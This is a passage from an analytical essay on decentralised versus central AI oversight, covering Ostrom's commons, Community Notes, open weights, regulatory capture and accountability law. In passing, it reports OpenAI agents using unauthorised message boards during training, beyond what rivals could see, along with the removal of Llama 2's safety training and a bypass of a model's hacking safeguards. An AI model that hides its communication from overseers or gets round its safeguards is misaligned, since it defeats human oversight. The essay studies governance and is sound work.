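They add that few places meet all five conditions, and that local institutions often fail when change is rapid. Frontier AI arguably meets the third, since developers talk to each other and staff move between companies. It clearly fails the first, because OpenAI's agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May, where no rival company could have seen them. It also clearly fails the second, because the cyber tasks that models can complete have been doubling in length every few months, whereas Valencia's farmers had centuries to adjust their rules. The fourth gets harder to meet as costs fall and more developers enter. As for the fifth, six companies have promised to accept audits but have agreed to no penalties.

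Self-governing groups also learn from small mistakes. If a farmer takes too much water, a neighbour loses part of a crop and the group can change the rule next season. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, warn that this may not work for AI, because people may understand a defect shared by many products too late to intervene. That is a serious concern when hospitals and power grids share a model. It matters less when an agent books the wrong flight, and peer networks could learn a lot from accidents like that.

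The biggest difference is who gets hurt. When a farmer steals water in Valencia, the victim lives along the same canal and can take him to the weekly water court. Most people at risk from a frontier model have no dealings with its developer. A club of AI companies could therefore follow all eight of Ostrom's principles and serve its members well while doing little for anyone else.

Ostrom's research is more persuasive as a case for listening to people outside the centre. In the 1980s, Canadian fishery scientists believed that northern cod were recovering, and the government set generous catch limits. According to Dietz and colleagues, fishermen near the shore were catching smaller and smaller cod and doubted the estimates. The fishermen were right, and the fishery collapsed.

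### Professional bodies instead of communities

Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails* builds on Ostrom but rejects the most common way of applying her work to AI. Groups such as the AI Now Institute want to move authority from companies and regulators to the communities that AI affects. The essay objects that nobody has said which communities these are, and that the people who attend participatory meetings are usually activists, academics and professionals. Communities that wanted their own small AI models would also need somebody to pay for computing power and enforce common standards.

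The first two objections are good. The essay is less convincing when it says that a world of small models would miss out on public goods like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold is itself a specialised model, and tiny compared with those behind popular chatbots.

Cosmos would put professional bodies in charge of how people use AI in their own fields. Oncologists learn from daily practice where an AI tool helps and where it fails, and a central regulator can't know this in advance. A medical board could refuse to certify practices that rely on an unsafe tool, and an insurer could charge doctors more for ignoring professional advice. Governments would coordinate on problems that no profession can handle, such as protecting frontier models from theft and setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

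This is a sensible plan for everyday accidents. A profession keeps a register, so everybody knows who its members are. But a commenter on the essay pointed out that the people in Ostrom's cases wanted their resource to last, whereas taxi drivers might call a self-driving car unsafe because it threatens their jobs. Oncologists may have the opposite bias and call a tool safe if it saves them time, since their patients suffer most of the harm when it fails.

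Valencia's upper layer also differs from the one Cosmos proposes. The syndics on the water court are farmers elected by other farmers, and they know the canals as well as anyone. Under Cosmos's plan, the officials who set thresholds for dangerous capabilities would not be oncologists, and they would need their own testers. Cosmos acknowledges that professional bodies, however many there are, cannot undo the concentration of frontier AI in a few companies. For catastrophic risks, its plan therefore relies mainly on the kind of specialist authority that many advocates of decentralisation hope to avoid.

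### How engineers look after the internet

Komaitis prefers the internet as a model because no single institution runs it. The Internet Engineering Task Force writes the technical standards that let different networks exchange data. Regional registries hand out the numerical addresses that identify machines, and another organisation, ICANN, coordinates identifiers such as domain names.

Security developed in the same piecemeal way. In November 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and slowed down thousands of them, perhaps a tenth of those then online. The response was chaotic because nobody was in charge of it. The US government soon funded a coordination centre, CERT, at Carnegie Mellon University, but it never became a global authority. Companies, universities and governments set up their own incident-response teams, and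 in 1990 some of these teams founded the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or FIRST, to share information across borders.

The Internet Engineering Task Force's formal rules come close to governance without experts, since anyone can join its discussions and it relies on "rough consensus" instead of formal votes. But someone who doesn't understand network engineering would struggle to follow the discussions, let alone influence them. FIRST's members are professional security teams. Komaitis says explicitly that he wants to distribute expertise and doesn't want every participant to have an equal seat.

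These networks have been better at repairing damage than at preventing it. In February 2008 Pakistan's telephone company tried to block YouTube inside the country and accidentally directed YouTube's traffic from the rest of the internet to Pakistan. Engineers at several companies fixed this in about two hours. But a standard that helps network operators detect such false directions wasn't published until 2012, and it didn't cover half of the internet's routes until 2024, because each operator decides whether to adopt it.

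For AI, Komaitis wants many national testing centres that can reproduce each other's results and share reports of incidents. A researcher in Nairobi might notice a risk involving local languages that a tester in Silicon Valley would miss. Such a network would improve on two or three well-funded institutes with similar staff. But a testing centre in Nairobi can't switch off a model that runs in an American data centre, whereas an incident-response team can disconnect its own machines. The centre would also need permission from the developer or the developer's government to examine an unreleased model.

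Komaitis accepts that AI is far more concentrated than the internet. Chesterman (2026) gives this difference more weight in *Architecture Without an Architect?*. A few private companies decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it, and they may have little reason to cooperate. He grants that overlapping institutions can experiment and learn from each other, but warns that this takes time. These institutions also leave out many countries. The United Nations found in 2024 that only seven countries had joined all seven of the most important international AI initiatives, and about a hundred had joined none.

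### Agreement between opponents

Community Notes, on the social network X, comes closest to large-scale oversight without experts. Users write short corrections to misleading posts, other users rate them, and a formula determines which notes everybody sees. Nearly a million people had written or rated at least one note by the end of 2024.

The formula looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, explains how the main version predicts each rating, where 1 means helpful and 0 means unhelpful:

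predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

Here *μ* is the overall average and *i*ᵤ is how generously the rater tends to rate. The software uses past ratings to place each rater at a position *f*ᵤ on a scale of viewpoints, and gives the note a position *f*ₙ on the same scale. The term *i*ₙ measures the note's helpfulness after removing the effects of generosity and shared opinion. X publishes a note if *i*ₙ is at least 0.40, *f*ₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes further checks.

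Suppose raters sit at +1 or −1 on the scale and would give an average note 0.5. If everyone at +1 rates a note 1 and everyone at −1 rates it 0, shared opinion explains all the ratings, so *i*ₙ is zero. X won't publish the note even if its supporters outnumber its opponents nine to one. If both sides rate it 1, *i*ₙ rises towards 0.5. The formula behaves as if each note started with about nine ratings that add nothing to *i*ₙ, so with *k* real ratings *i*ₙ is roughly 0.5 × *k*/(*k* + 9), which reaches 0.40 at 36 ratings.

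The notes that are published are usually good. In one study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of notes on Covid vaccines accurate. Other studies found that a note reduced resharing of a misleading post by 45% to 62%.

Community Notes does much worse on speed and coverage. X publishes only 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Historically, about 80% of a post's engagement happened before a note appeared. If resharing follows the same pattern, a note that halves the remaining reshares prevents only about a tenth of the total. The Straits Times' *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says* (2026) reports that NewsGuard, which rates news sites, found no note on 93.1% of the false claims it examined about November's midterm elections.

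A better formula would improve coverage more than speed. Laprevotte tested a rule that publishes a note once its ratings are stronger than those of several notes X has already published. On ten months of past data, the rule would have added about 36,000 notes that raters considered roughly as helpful as those X published. For notes that both systems published, the rule would typically have saved less than an hour.

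*Community Notes* (2025) points out that the search for agreement can also neglect claims that are verifiably true or false but still divide people. A correct warning about an AI model might never appear if enthusiasts for the technology kept rating it unhelpful. Raters can cheat as well, and in simulations a coordinated group of 5% to 20% of them could suppress accurate notes it disliked.

Community Notes still draws on experts, since its volunteers frequently rely on the work of professional fact-checkers, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025). Eight AI programs now write half of X's notes, according to Indicator's *AI Community Notes tracker*. DiResta (2026), in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms*, says that X itself runs the six that dominate. Human raters still decide which notes appear, as Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026) emphasise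 in *Community-driven API and AI writer design for openly scaling Community Notes*, but they increasingly choose among drafts from X, the company whose posts they are checking.

A similar system could work well for public claims about AI, such as an advertisement that exaggerates a model's safety record, but not for unreleased models, which the raters couldn't examine.

### Defences first

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, is an admirer of Community Notes. He includes it in a broader programme that he calls "d/acc", for defensive or decentralised acceleration, which he set out in *My techno-optimism* (2023). His reasoning goes roughly like this:

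1. When attacking is easier than defending, people need a powerful protector, who may then abuse them.
2. When defending is easier, small groups can look after themselves, as the Swiss have done in their mountains.
3. The balance depends partly on which technologies people choose to develop.
4. So they should speed up the ones that protect people without putting anyone in charge.

His examples include cleaner indoor air to slow epidemics, early detection of new diseases, and software that is much harder to hack. Narayanan and Kapoor want many of the same measures, and call this approach resilience. These measures are worth having no matter who oversees AI.

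The defences may not be ready in time, a risk Buterin takes seriously. In a follow-up essay in January 2025, he suggested making developers and users legally liable for harm. In case that wasn't enough, he considered making large AI chips stop working unless three international bodies approved them every week. In an emergency, those bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. The approval would cover every chip or none, so the bodies couldn't make exceptions. They would still hold a very large central power, even though Buterin is one of the best-known advocates of decentralisation.

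Many people who share Buterin's distrust of central power also support open weights. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and when they are open, anyone can download them and run, study or change the model without asking permission. Open weights are the most direct answer to Howard's fear that a few companies will control AI. They also let scientists examine a model independently and let a hospital use one while keeping patients' records on its own computers. Windows on Theory warns that America is falling behind on open weights while closed models face growing restrictions, and that both trends make a decentralised future less likely.

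Ostrom's work supports open weights less than it may seem to. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) stresses the difference between a governed commons, which has members and rules, and open access, which has neither. Valencia's farmers could fine someone who stole water and let him draw it again the next month. The developer of an open model can't fine anyone who misuses it, and can't fix or recall copies that people have already downloaded. Only one developer has to misjudge the danger for a dangerous model to be released, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

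Safeguards don't solve this, because users can remove them. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues stripped most of the safety training from Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model for less than $200. A more promising method is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Kyle O'Brien and colleagues did this with texts on dangerous biology for some small models, and reported in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) that the models resisted extensive attempts to teach them the material later. But the models could still use such information when someone put it in a prompt, so the method wouldn't stop an attacker who already had the right documents.

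Developers also argue that a new open model adds little risk if similar ones are already available. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI was already selling, and only slightly better at biology than other open models. This was a reasonable argument for releasing that model, but if every developer relied on the same argument, small increases in risk could add up to a large one that no single company had decided to take.

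The gap between open and closed models may matter more than any one release. AISI estimated that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, which gives software companies some time to find and repair weaknesses with help from the best closed models. A similar gap in biology would be much more dangerous because defences can take longer to develop. Even with exceptionally fast work, Britain approved its first Covid vaccine almost 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

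## Who is easier for industry to capture?

Every way of overseeing AI relies on people whom AI companies could win over, whether those people work for a regulator, an auditing firm or a standards group. Regulatory capture is when an industry steers its overseers towards its own interests and away from the public's. Opponents of a central AI regulator often predict that it would be captured. Many also assume that auditors, markets and networks would be harder to capture, which is much less obvious.

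### How companies win over their overseers

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that industries usually acquire regulation and run it for their own benefit. One of his examples was America's limits on oil imports, which he said cost the country at least $5 billion a year. That was about $25 per American, too little for most people to campaign about, while the oil companies gained enough to pay for lobbyists. A cash subsidy of $2.5 billion would have suited the companies equally well, except that new firms would have entered the industry to claim a share. Stigler therefore expected that any industry with enough political power would ask the government to keep new firms out.

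Railways used the same method against trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with the trains.

AI companies have a similarly concentrated interest in AI rules. OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*. At that rate, they spend the equivalent of the government AI testing centre's annual budget every four months. Meta alone spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026). Election spending is far larger, with AI companies, executives and investors giving over $180 million to political groups before November's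 midterms, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Some of this money supports opposing policies, since Anthropic has funded a group that wants stricter rules, while OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has funded one that wants lighter ones.

Companies can also influence overseers through what they tell them. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 anonymous interviews in early 2024 with congressional staff, academics and think-tank experts, mostly American. None worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of ways to influence policy, let them add others, and asked which mattered most for AI. Agenda-setting, or steering which problems and solutions officials discuss, came up in 15 interviews, lobbying and similar advocacy in 13, and control of information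 in nine. One interviewee said companies like to argue over technical details because officials usually lose those arguments.

Jobs and funding give companies another kind of influence. Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that American patent examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. Two of Wei and colleagues' interviewees independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French official who co-founded the AI company Mistral and then lobbied for a provision of the EU's AI Act that would have exempted the company. Interviewees in ten interviews mentioned the industry's influence on universities, which often need its money and computers. METR similarly depended on OpenAI when it used free computing credits from the company to investigate it, although METR disclosed this.

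Overseers may also come to share the industry's outlook, even without a bribe or job offer. The legal scholar James Kwak calls this cultural capture. An official may admire the people she regulates, or assume that only someone who builds AI can understand its dangers. The status of AI companies and their staff came up in seven interviews, and one interviewee thought politicians enjoyed being close to "the cool tech CEO".

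### Influence is not yet capture

People allege capture far more often than they prove it. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the repeal of America's first federal railway law. He predicted that the commission enforcing it would gradually adopt the railways' view. Scholars have quoted his letter ever since as evidence of capture, but Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, point out that it proves only what Olney expected. They set a stricter test. Someone who alleges capture should:

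1. Say what policy would serve the public, in terms that other people could show to be wrong.
2. Show that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted.
3. Show that the industry deliberately worked for the change, and effectively enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it.

The third requirement calls for evidence like Boeing's minutes about playing down MCAS, rather than lobbying totals, because a company can spend heavily on lobbying and lose, or win a change that was good for everyone. Carpenter and Moss admit that their standard will miss some real cases, since companies rarely write down their intentions.

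Carpenter and Moss also distinguish degrees of capture. Suppose an AI regulator would catch 90 of every 100 dangerous models without interference, but catches only 60 after years of lobbying. If catching those 60 is worth more than the regulator costs, capture is weak, and abolishing the regulator would make the public worse off. Capture is strong when the public would be better off with no regulation, or with a completely new system. Stigler mostly worried about industries that obtained rules to keep out competitors. Carpenter and Moss think recent cases more often involve industries that weaken the rules or their enforcement. They call this corrosive capture, and deregulation can't cure it.

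Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees did not think American AI policy was captured in 2024, though many worried about the industry's influence. They mainly feared weak rules or none. Only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors, and one of those thought it pointless to add legal barriers to entering a business that already needs billion-dollar training runs. The sample was small, and the list of methods may have prompted some answers, so the counts are only a rough guide to what insiders notice.

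Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) are more alarmed in *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*. They searched news articles about large AI events for methods of influence and identified 27 patterns of "corporate capture", according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. By Carpenter and Moss's standard, such a catalogue can help show where to look for capture, but not how often the methods worked.

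The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a harder case. It explains how developers can comply with the AI Act. Independent experts led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which campaign against corporate lobbying, complained that developers got their own workshops with the experts in charge, while other participants had far less chance to speak. Between drafts, large-scale discrimination moved from the list of risks developers must assess to an optional list. The companies plainly had better access, and on one view of the public interest the rules got worse. But nobody has shown that lobbying caused the change, and the drafters may have made it because they found the evidence for that risk weaker. Meta refused to sign the final version, which is some evidence that the industry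 didn't get everything it wanted.

### Anthropic, accused from both sides

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers, so it had no reason to harm them. He added that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with annual revenue below $500 million.

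Amodei's reply is fairly strong against the charge that Anthropic wanted to keep out newcomers, because the law's heaviest duties fall on Anthropic and its largest rivals. It is weaker against a subtler motive that one of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described. A large company may ask the government to require what it already does, so that only its competitors have to spend more. Even if Anthropic had that motive, Sacks would still need to show that the law was bad for the public.

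A year later, safety advocates accused Anthropic of wanting too little regulation. On October 16, 2026, Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had given to some congressional offices. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that developers could pay their own evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws.

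Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, said that Anthropic's bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and that Anthropic's bill arguably made dangerous releases legally harder to stop than they are today. He thought it looked like a victory for the company's business interests over its safety concerns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, objected that the government would have to persuade a court before it could block a model, and that its only information from inside the company might come from an evaluator the company had picked.

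Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that the draft was a translation of ideas the company had promoted publicly for months, and that it left out some things the company wanted. He said the damage thresholds came from California law, and that courts should apply a meaningful standard because officials could abuse the power to halt a model. The government would also keep its other powers, including export controls. He accepted that the draft could be improved and promised to revise the section on state laws.

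In December Amodei went further, conceding that Anthropic should not have presented the text as a complete bill and that the section overriding state laws was too broad, according to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”* (2026). But he denied that the company had given up on strict regulation. He promised to support compulsory testing and audits, evaluators with access similar to employees', waiting periods to slow AI's self-improvement, and powers to delay or stop dangerous releases. He said federal law should mainly set a minimum that states could exceed.

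The draft never became law, so it can't be a completed case of capture. It was a private attempt to influence Congress. Whether it was also an attempt at corrosive capture depends on whether Anthropic preferred a weak law or thought a stronger one couldn't pass. The draft's critics were right to worry about evaluators whom developers choose and pay, as the Gujarat trial showed. What Anthropic supports over the next few months will be better evidence of its intentions than either side's account of the draft.

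### Capture without a regulator

Concentrated interests remain influential when participation is open, because the people with the most at stake are the most likely to take part. American agencies must let anyone comment on most proposed rules. Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee examined more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments, and reported in 2006 that business comments changed the final rules while other comments had little effect.

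Some participants in a public consultation may be fake. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received over 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring some websites. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies produced about 8.5 million of these, and one college student who opposed the repeal produced 7.7 million. AI models now make it easy to write millions of comments that sound different.

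A citizens' assembly is harder for industry to capture because nobody knows whom to lobby until the lottery takes place, and members don't depend on the industry for their next job. A company would have more success influencing the briefing materials or sponsoring the assembly.

When companies can choose among overseers, the overseers have a reason to be lenient. Carpenter and Moss describe how American banks arranged to be supervised by the least rigorous regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision, which depended on fees from the institutions it supervised. Another lender, Washington Mutual, paid at least 12% of the agency's revenue. Both companies made huge numbers of bad loans. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress abolished the agency after the financial crisis. California's AI verifiers could have the same reason to be lenient.

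Decentralised autonomous organisations, or DAOs, are a direct test of removing central authority. Their members vote on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls, and software carries out many of the results. Votes usually come with tokens that anyone can buy. In 2022 the data company Chainalysis examined ten major DAOs and found that fewer than 1% of token holders had 90% of the voting power. Low turnout gives large holders even more power. If the owners of only a tenth of the tokens vote, someone with slightly more than 5% of all tokens can outvote the other voters combined.

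A buyer doesn't need to keep the tokens. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency for a few seconds, used it to get more than two-thirds of the votes in the project Beanstalk, and passed a proposal that sent the project's funds to the attacker. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. AI companies are among the world's richest organisations, so a system that sold votes on AI safety would be an easy target for them.

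### Are many bodies harder to capture than one?

*Both eyes open* (2023) argues that a market with many private regulators would probably resist capture better than a single public regulator, because their responsibilities would be diverse and overlapping, but it acknowledges that it doesn't model this. Whether they would depends on what happens when the regulators disagree.

Suppose a developer wants approval for a model that an honest overseer would reject, and has an independent 30% chance of capturing each overseer.

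| Rule for approval | 1 overseer | 3 overseers | 5 overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must approve | 30% | 3% | 0.2% |
| A majority must approve | 30% | 22% | 16% |
| Any one is enough | 30% | 66% | 83% |

If a developer has probability *c* of capturing any one of *n* overseers, it succeeds with probability *c*ⁿ when every overseer can block the model. When one lenient overseer is enough, the probability is 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ, the same formula as for the unilateralist's curse. Supporters of distributed governance are therefore right that adding overseers makes capture harder when each has a veto. In a market where the developer picks its own regulator, however, adding regulators makes capture easier unless some public body can remove the lenient ones.

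Several vetoes also help less if the overseers share the same weaknesses. Suppose half of the 30% comes from a shared cause, such as dependence on the industry for jobs. Three overseers with vetoes would then all be captured about 15% of the time, five times as often as in the table. A dozen audit firms whose staff all hope to work for the same six AI companies may provide little more protection than one.

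Adding bodies with a veto also makes it easier for a group to stop a safe and useful model, because the group needs to capture only one of them. Ball argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for rules to keep out competitors, and that an AI regulator would attract pressure from many other groups whose income AI threatens, including teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies. How many vetoes to have depends on whether wrongful approvals or wrongful refusals would do more harm. A few independent vetoes seem worth the risk of delay for a model that might help build a pathogen, but probably not for a tool that drafts wills.

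This arithmetic is also why the argument over state laws matters so much. If federal law sets only a minimum, a developer that wants to sell one model throughout the United States has to satisfy the strictest state, even if it has won over Congress. If federal law overrides state laws, the developer only has to win over Congress. Carpenter and Moss note that in the 1990s and early 2000s two federal agencies, including the Office of Thrift Supervision, ruled that state mortgage laws didn't apply to the lenders they supervised, which removed a check shortly before many of those lenders got into trouble.

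It is also harder for the public to watch many oversight bodies than one. A company with billions in revenue can send a lobbyist to each. A newspaper or a small campaign group might follow one large agency, but it can't follow twelve auditors whose reports are private.

### Making capture harder

Overseers can't avoid companies altogether, because they need what the companies know. Wei and colleagues accept that some industry participation is desirable. Their recommendations include more technical expertise in government, more access for civil society, independent funding, and stricter ethics rules.

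Independent funding works only if a company can't take its money elsewhere. The Office of Thrift Supervision collected compulsory fees, but a bank could stop paying them by switching regulators. A common fund for AI auditors would avoid this if every developer had to contribute. It should cover computing power as well as salaries, or evaluators will still have to ask the companies they investigate for help. Politicians can still interfere with independent funding. America's consumer finance bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve to avoid annual budget fights, but in 2025 Congress cut the maximum it could draw by nearly half.

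Assigning auditors by lottery, as in the Gujarat trial, stops companies from choosing a lax one. Repeating the lottery every year adds protection. If one of four auditors is lax, a developer has a 25% chance of drawing it in any year but only about a 1.6% chance of drawing it three years in a row. A strict auditor drawn in a later year would have a good chance of finding what the lax one missed, though perhaps too late if the model was dangerous. The method needs several competent auditors, but few organisations can examine a frontier model properly today.

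Cooling-off periods, which stop overseers from joining a company they have recently overseen, have less certain benefits. The patent study suggests that the hope of a job can make officials lenient. But Ed deHaan and colleagues found in 2015 that lawyers at America's financial markets regulator who later joined private law firms had generally been tougher in their cases, possibly because toughness advertised their skill. A long ban could also discourage AI researchers from working for the government. Banning them only from companies they had audited, and paying them during the waiting period, would deter fewer of them than banning them from the whole industry.

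A public advocate is an official who argues for people too scattered to hire a lobbyist. Many American states have one for electricity customers. Adam Fremeth, Guy Holburn and Pablo Spiller reported in 2014 that regulators in states with these advocates tended to allow electricity companies lower profits. However, states that create advocates may be tougher on those companies anyway. A public advocate in AI regulation could challenge a weak audit or demand another test, but to do that well she would need her own technical staff and the right to see the developer's secret evidence.

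## Who answers when oversight fails?

A public advocate can object before a bad decision is made, but the people it harms need somebody to answer for it afterwards. In 2007 the political scientist Mark Bovens broke accountability into parts. A decision-maker has to explain the decision to a forum, such as a court, a parliament or a boss. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the decision-maker may then face consequences.

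An arrangement can have some of these parts without the others. Anthropic explained its safety evidence to METR, and METR could judge it, but nothing had to happen when METR found it inadequate. American voters can punish a president's party for a bad decision about an AI model, but they can't judge a decision he keeps secret.

### The problem of many hands

Many officials contribute to most government decisions, so it is often hard to say who is responsible for a bad one. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands in 1980. Blaming the person at the top is unfair if she couldn't have known about the problem, and if the whole organisation is blamed, no individual is held responsible. Thompson thought people should answer for what they personally did or failed to do, even if others contributed just as much.

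Holding individuals responsible when oversight fails is hard in practice. Many people at Boeing and the FAA had a part in approving the 737 MAX. Prosecutors charged only one of them, a Boeing pilot who had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. His lawyers called him a scapegoat, and in 2022 a jury acquitted him after deliberating for less than two hours.

Voting rules can make the problem better or worse. Suppose a committee of five approves a dangerous AI model by four votes to one. Each of the four can truthfully say that the model would have passed without her vote. If approval had to be unanimous, any member could have stopped the model, so nobody would have that excuse.

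AI systems now do some of the work of oversight too. METR's investigators relied on an AI model to read most of OpenAI's records, and it misread at least one. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026), in *The Digital Gorilla*, point out that legal rules on delegating decisions, giving reasons and court review all assume a human decision-maker. A model can produce an explanation, but fining or dismissing it would achieve nothing, so a person has to answer for what it does.

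### What the law asks of an expert agency

American law has a long history of controlling officials who know more than the people supervising them. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, uses that history to suggest how people might supervise AI systems that help with governance. His account is just as useful for a human AI regulator. The main controls work like this:

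1. Congress passes a law that gives the agency a job and an "intelligible principle" to guide it. On questions of major importance, Congress has to be explicit about what it is handing over.
2. The agency publishes a proposed rule and considers comments from the public.
3. It gives its true reasons for the final decision. It can't invent better ones later.
4. A court checks whether the agency considered the evidence and followed the required steps.

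Judges can review an agency's reasoning without being experts. In 1981 America's road safety agency scrapped a rule that would have required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, mainly because carmakers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1983, partly because the agency had never explained why it didn't require airbags alone. A court could also reject an AI agency's approval of a model if the agency had ignored a warning from its own testers.

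But court review is weakest against inaction, which is how regulators have most often failed. NISA and the Federal Reserve did too little about dangers they knew of, and since 1985 American courts have usually refused to review an agency's decision not to act. Victims can't easily sue the agency for damages either. After a fire on a Boeing 707 killed most of the people on board, the Supreme Court ruled in 1984 that the government was immune from claims that the FAA had certified the plane carelessly. An AI regulator that wrongly approved a model would probably have the same protection.

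The Supreme Court has since given judges more control over what agencies may do, in the 2024 case *Loper Bright*. The fisheries agency had made some herring boats carry observers and pay for them, at up to about $710 a day, though the law didn't clearly allow it to charge those boats. For 40 years, courts had accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice, and judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. Caputo reads the decision as a finding that agencies had too much autonomy and too little oversight.

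An AI agency that wanted developers to pay for evaluators inside their offices could run into the same problem as the fisheries agency. Congress can avoid this by clearly authorising the charge, and it can let an agency define terms such as "frontier model". Judges still generally defer to an agency's reasonable findings of fact. The ruling makes agencies more answerable to courts, but Congress can still rely on experts. However, Congress will have to write more careful laws about a technology that changes every few months.

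### Whom the president can fire

A forum also needs some way to impose consequences, and the most direct is dismissal. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), six of the nine U.S. Supreme Court justices gave the president much more of this power. Congress had let a president remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump fired two Democratic members in March 2025 because their service didn't fit his priorities. The court upheld the firing and overruled the 1935 decision that had protected such officials.

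The majority argues that officials who enforce the law use the president's power, so they must answer to him, and he must answer to the voters. It adds that if he can't fire them, voters don't know whom to blame. Chief Justice Roberts quoted an earlier ruling: "The diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability." This is the problem of many hands, and it applies at least as much to a dozen private auditors as to an independent commission.

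Justice Sotomayor replied for the three dissenters that long terms and protection from dismissal let commissioners build expertise, and that they stop a president from using an agency to punish enemies and reward friends. She listed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the model for Adam Hamilton's proposed AI agency, among the agencies likely to lose their independence.

Voters would find it hard to use the power the majority gives them. A voter who dislikes how a president handled one AI model gets one vote every four years, which she must also use to express her views on taxes and wars. Trump also can't run again. Control by one person also blurs the roles of the officials under him. According to Austin, the trade commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is investigating several AI companies while serving on a presidential task force that manages the government's relationship with them.

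The ruling leaves some room for independent experts. The National Constitution Center notes that the court refused the same day to let Trump fire a governor of the Federal Reserve. The majority in *Slaughter* also suggested that bodies which only investigate and inform might not hold executive power. Congress might therefore be able to create an independent body that reads AI developers' records and reports what it finds, but can't give orders. Even that is uncertain, because the dissenters fear the ruling threatens the board that investigates chemical accidents.

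### A voluntary framework and a forced withdrawal

The US government's current system for frontier models relies almost entirely on the president and his appointees. Trump's June order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models it covers. It gives nobody a right to enforce against the government in court. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* adds that the order doesn't define the "trusted partners" who get early access to a model, or set a time when everyone else may use it.

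On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers. Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, reports that officials were worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards against misuse for hacking. Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. The department lifted the controls on June 30 after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

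If Anthropic's account is right, it lost two products for 18 days without a proper explanation. It would have struggled to challenge the decision in any case, because the Commerce Department's export controls rest mainly on a 2018 law that exempts them from the usual rules on public comment and from most court review. A company can still argue that officials violated the Constitution.

Other developers presumably noticed. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 at the government's request two weeks later, then waited until July for permission to launch it broadly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) also concludes that the administration has created a de facto licensing system. Its author had called the order an involuntary licensing system as soon as Trump signed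 it.

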